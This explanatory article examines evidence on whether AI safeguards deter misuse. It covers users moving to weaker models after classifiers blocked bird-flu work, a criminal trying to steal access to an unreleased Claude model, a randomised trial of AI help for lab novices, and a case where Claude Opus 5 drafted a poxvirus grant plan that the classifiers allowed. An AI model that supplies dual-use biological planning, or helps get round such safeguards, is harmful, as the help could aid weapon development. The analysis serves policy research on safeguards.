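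A researcher planning experiments on bird flu moved to weaker models because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work. All the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help, much less than its best models could have given. Developers hope for this outcome, in which a user who keeps trying gets less help.

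Anthropic doesn't allege that these scientists meant harm. The company has an interest in showing that its classifiers work and that competitors' models are more permissive, but it also published details that reflect badly on its own enforcement.

Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse includes only one case involving Fable 5 or the Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. This is consistent with strong safeguards keeping attackers away, but Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered. The account also includes only cases that Anthropic detected and considered most notable.

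After breaking into an AI company's test system, a Russian-speaking criminal targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to steal access to a stronger Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. More than a dozen approaches failed. Making models harder to jailbreak may therefore encourage attackers to steal privileged access, so developers also have to protect their test systems and vetted-access programmes.

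There is good evidence that safeguards lead some people to switch to other models, and some evidence that these people get less help as a result. There is very little evidence that safeguards made anyone give up. An attacker who abandons a plan after a refusal leaves almost the same record as a curious user who loses interest, so deterrence would be hard to detect even if it were common.

### What a laboratory trial found

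Most of these incidents have no comparison group, so unlike a randomised trial, they can't show what an attacker would have managed without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models helped 153 novices carry out practical work in a laboratory. The researchers registered their analysis plan before seeing which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved no more than about ten people.

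In the trial, the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This is important evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quickly turn a beginner into a capable biologist. Models had been outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but the trial shows that those scores don't translate directly into practical skill for the people using them.

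But AI could have helped without the trial finding a significant difference. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 5% of people without AI could finish the work. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 20%. If AI had doubled the rate to 10%, the trial would have missed the effect nearly four times in five. The 5% is invented, but for any difficult task, a trial of this size can rule out only large effects.

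The participants were also novices, and people with training may gain more. Talos found that experienced hackers benefited from AI in tasks such as finding unknown flaws, while beginners struggled to get beyond building tools. There were exceptions, including a hacker of beginner to intermediate skill who used AI to scan 9,180 computers and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them. A result from a biology laboratory is also a poor guide to hacking, because hacking involves no delicate work by hand.

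The models have also changed. Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. Being unable to rule out the danger is weaker than having evidence of it. Still, in one case Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone trying to strengthen one.

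Planning of this kind could help a trained scientist even if it did not improve a novice's hands-on skills. A new trial would have to include both trained people and novices, use late-2026 models, and recruit enough participants to detect a modest effect. To measure the danger from jailbreaks specifically, it would also need a group using jailbroken models, since a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse.
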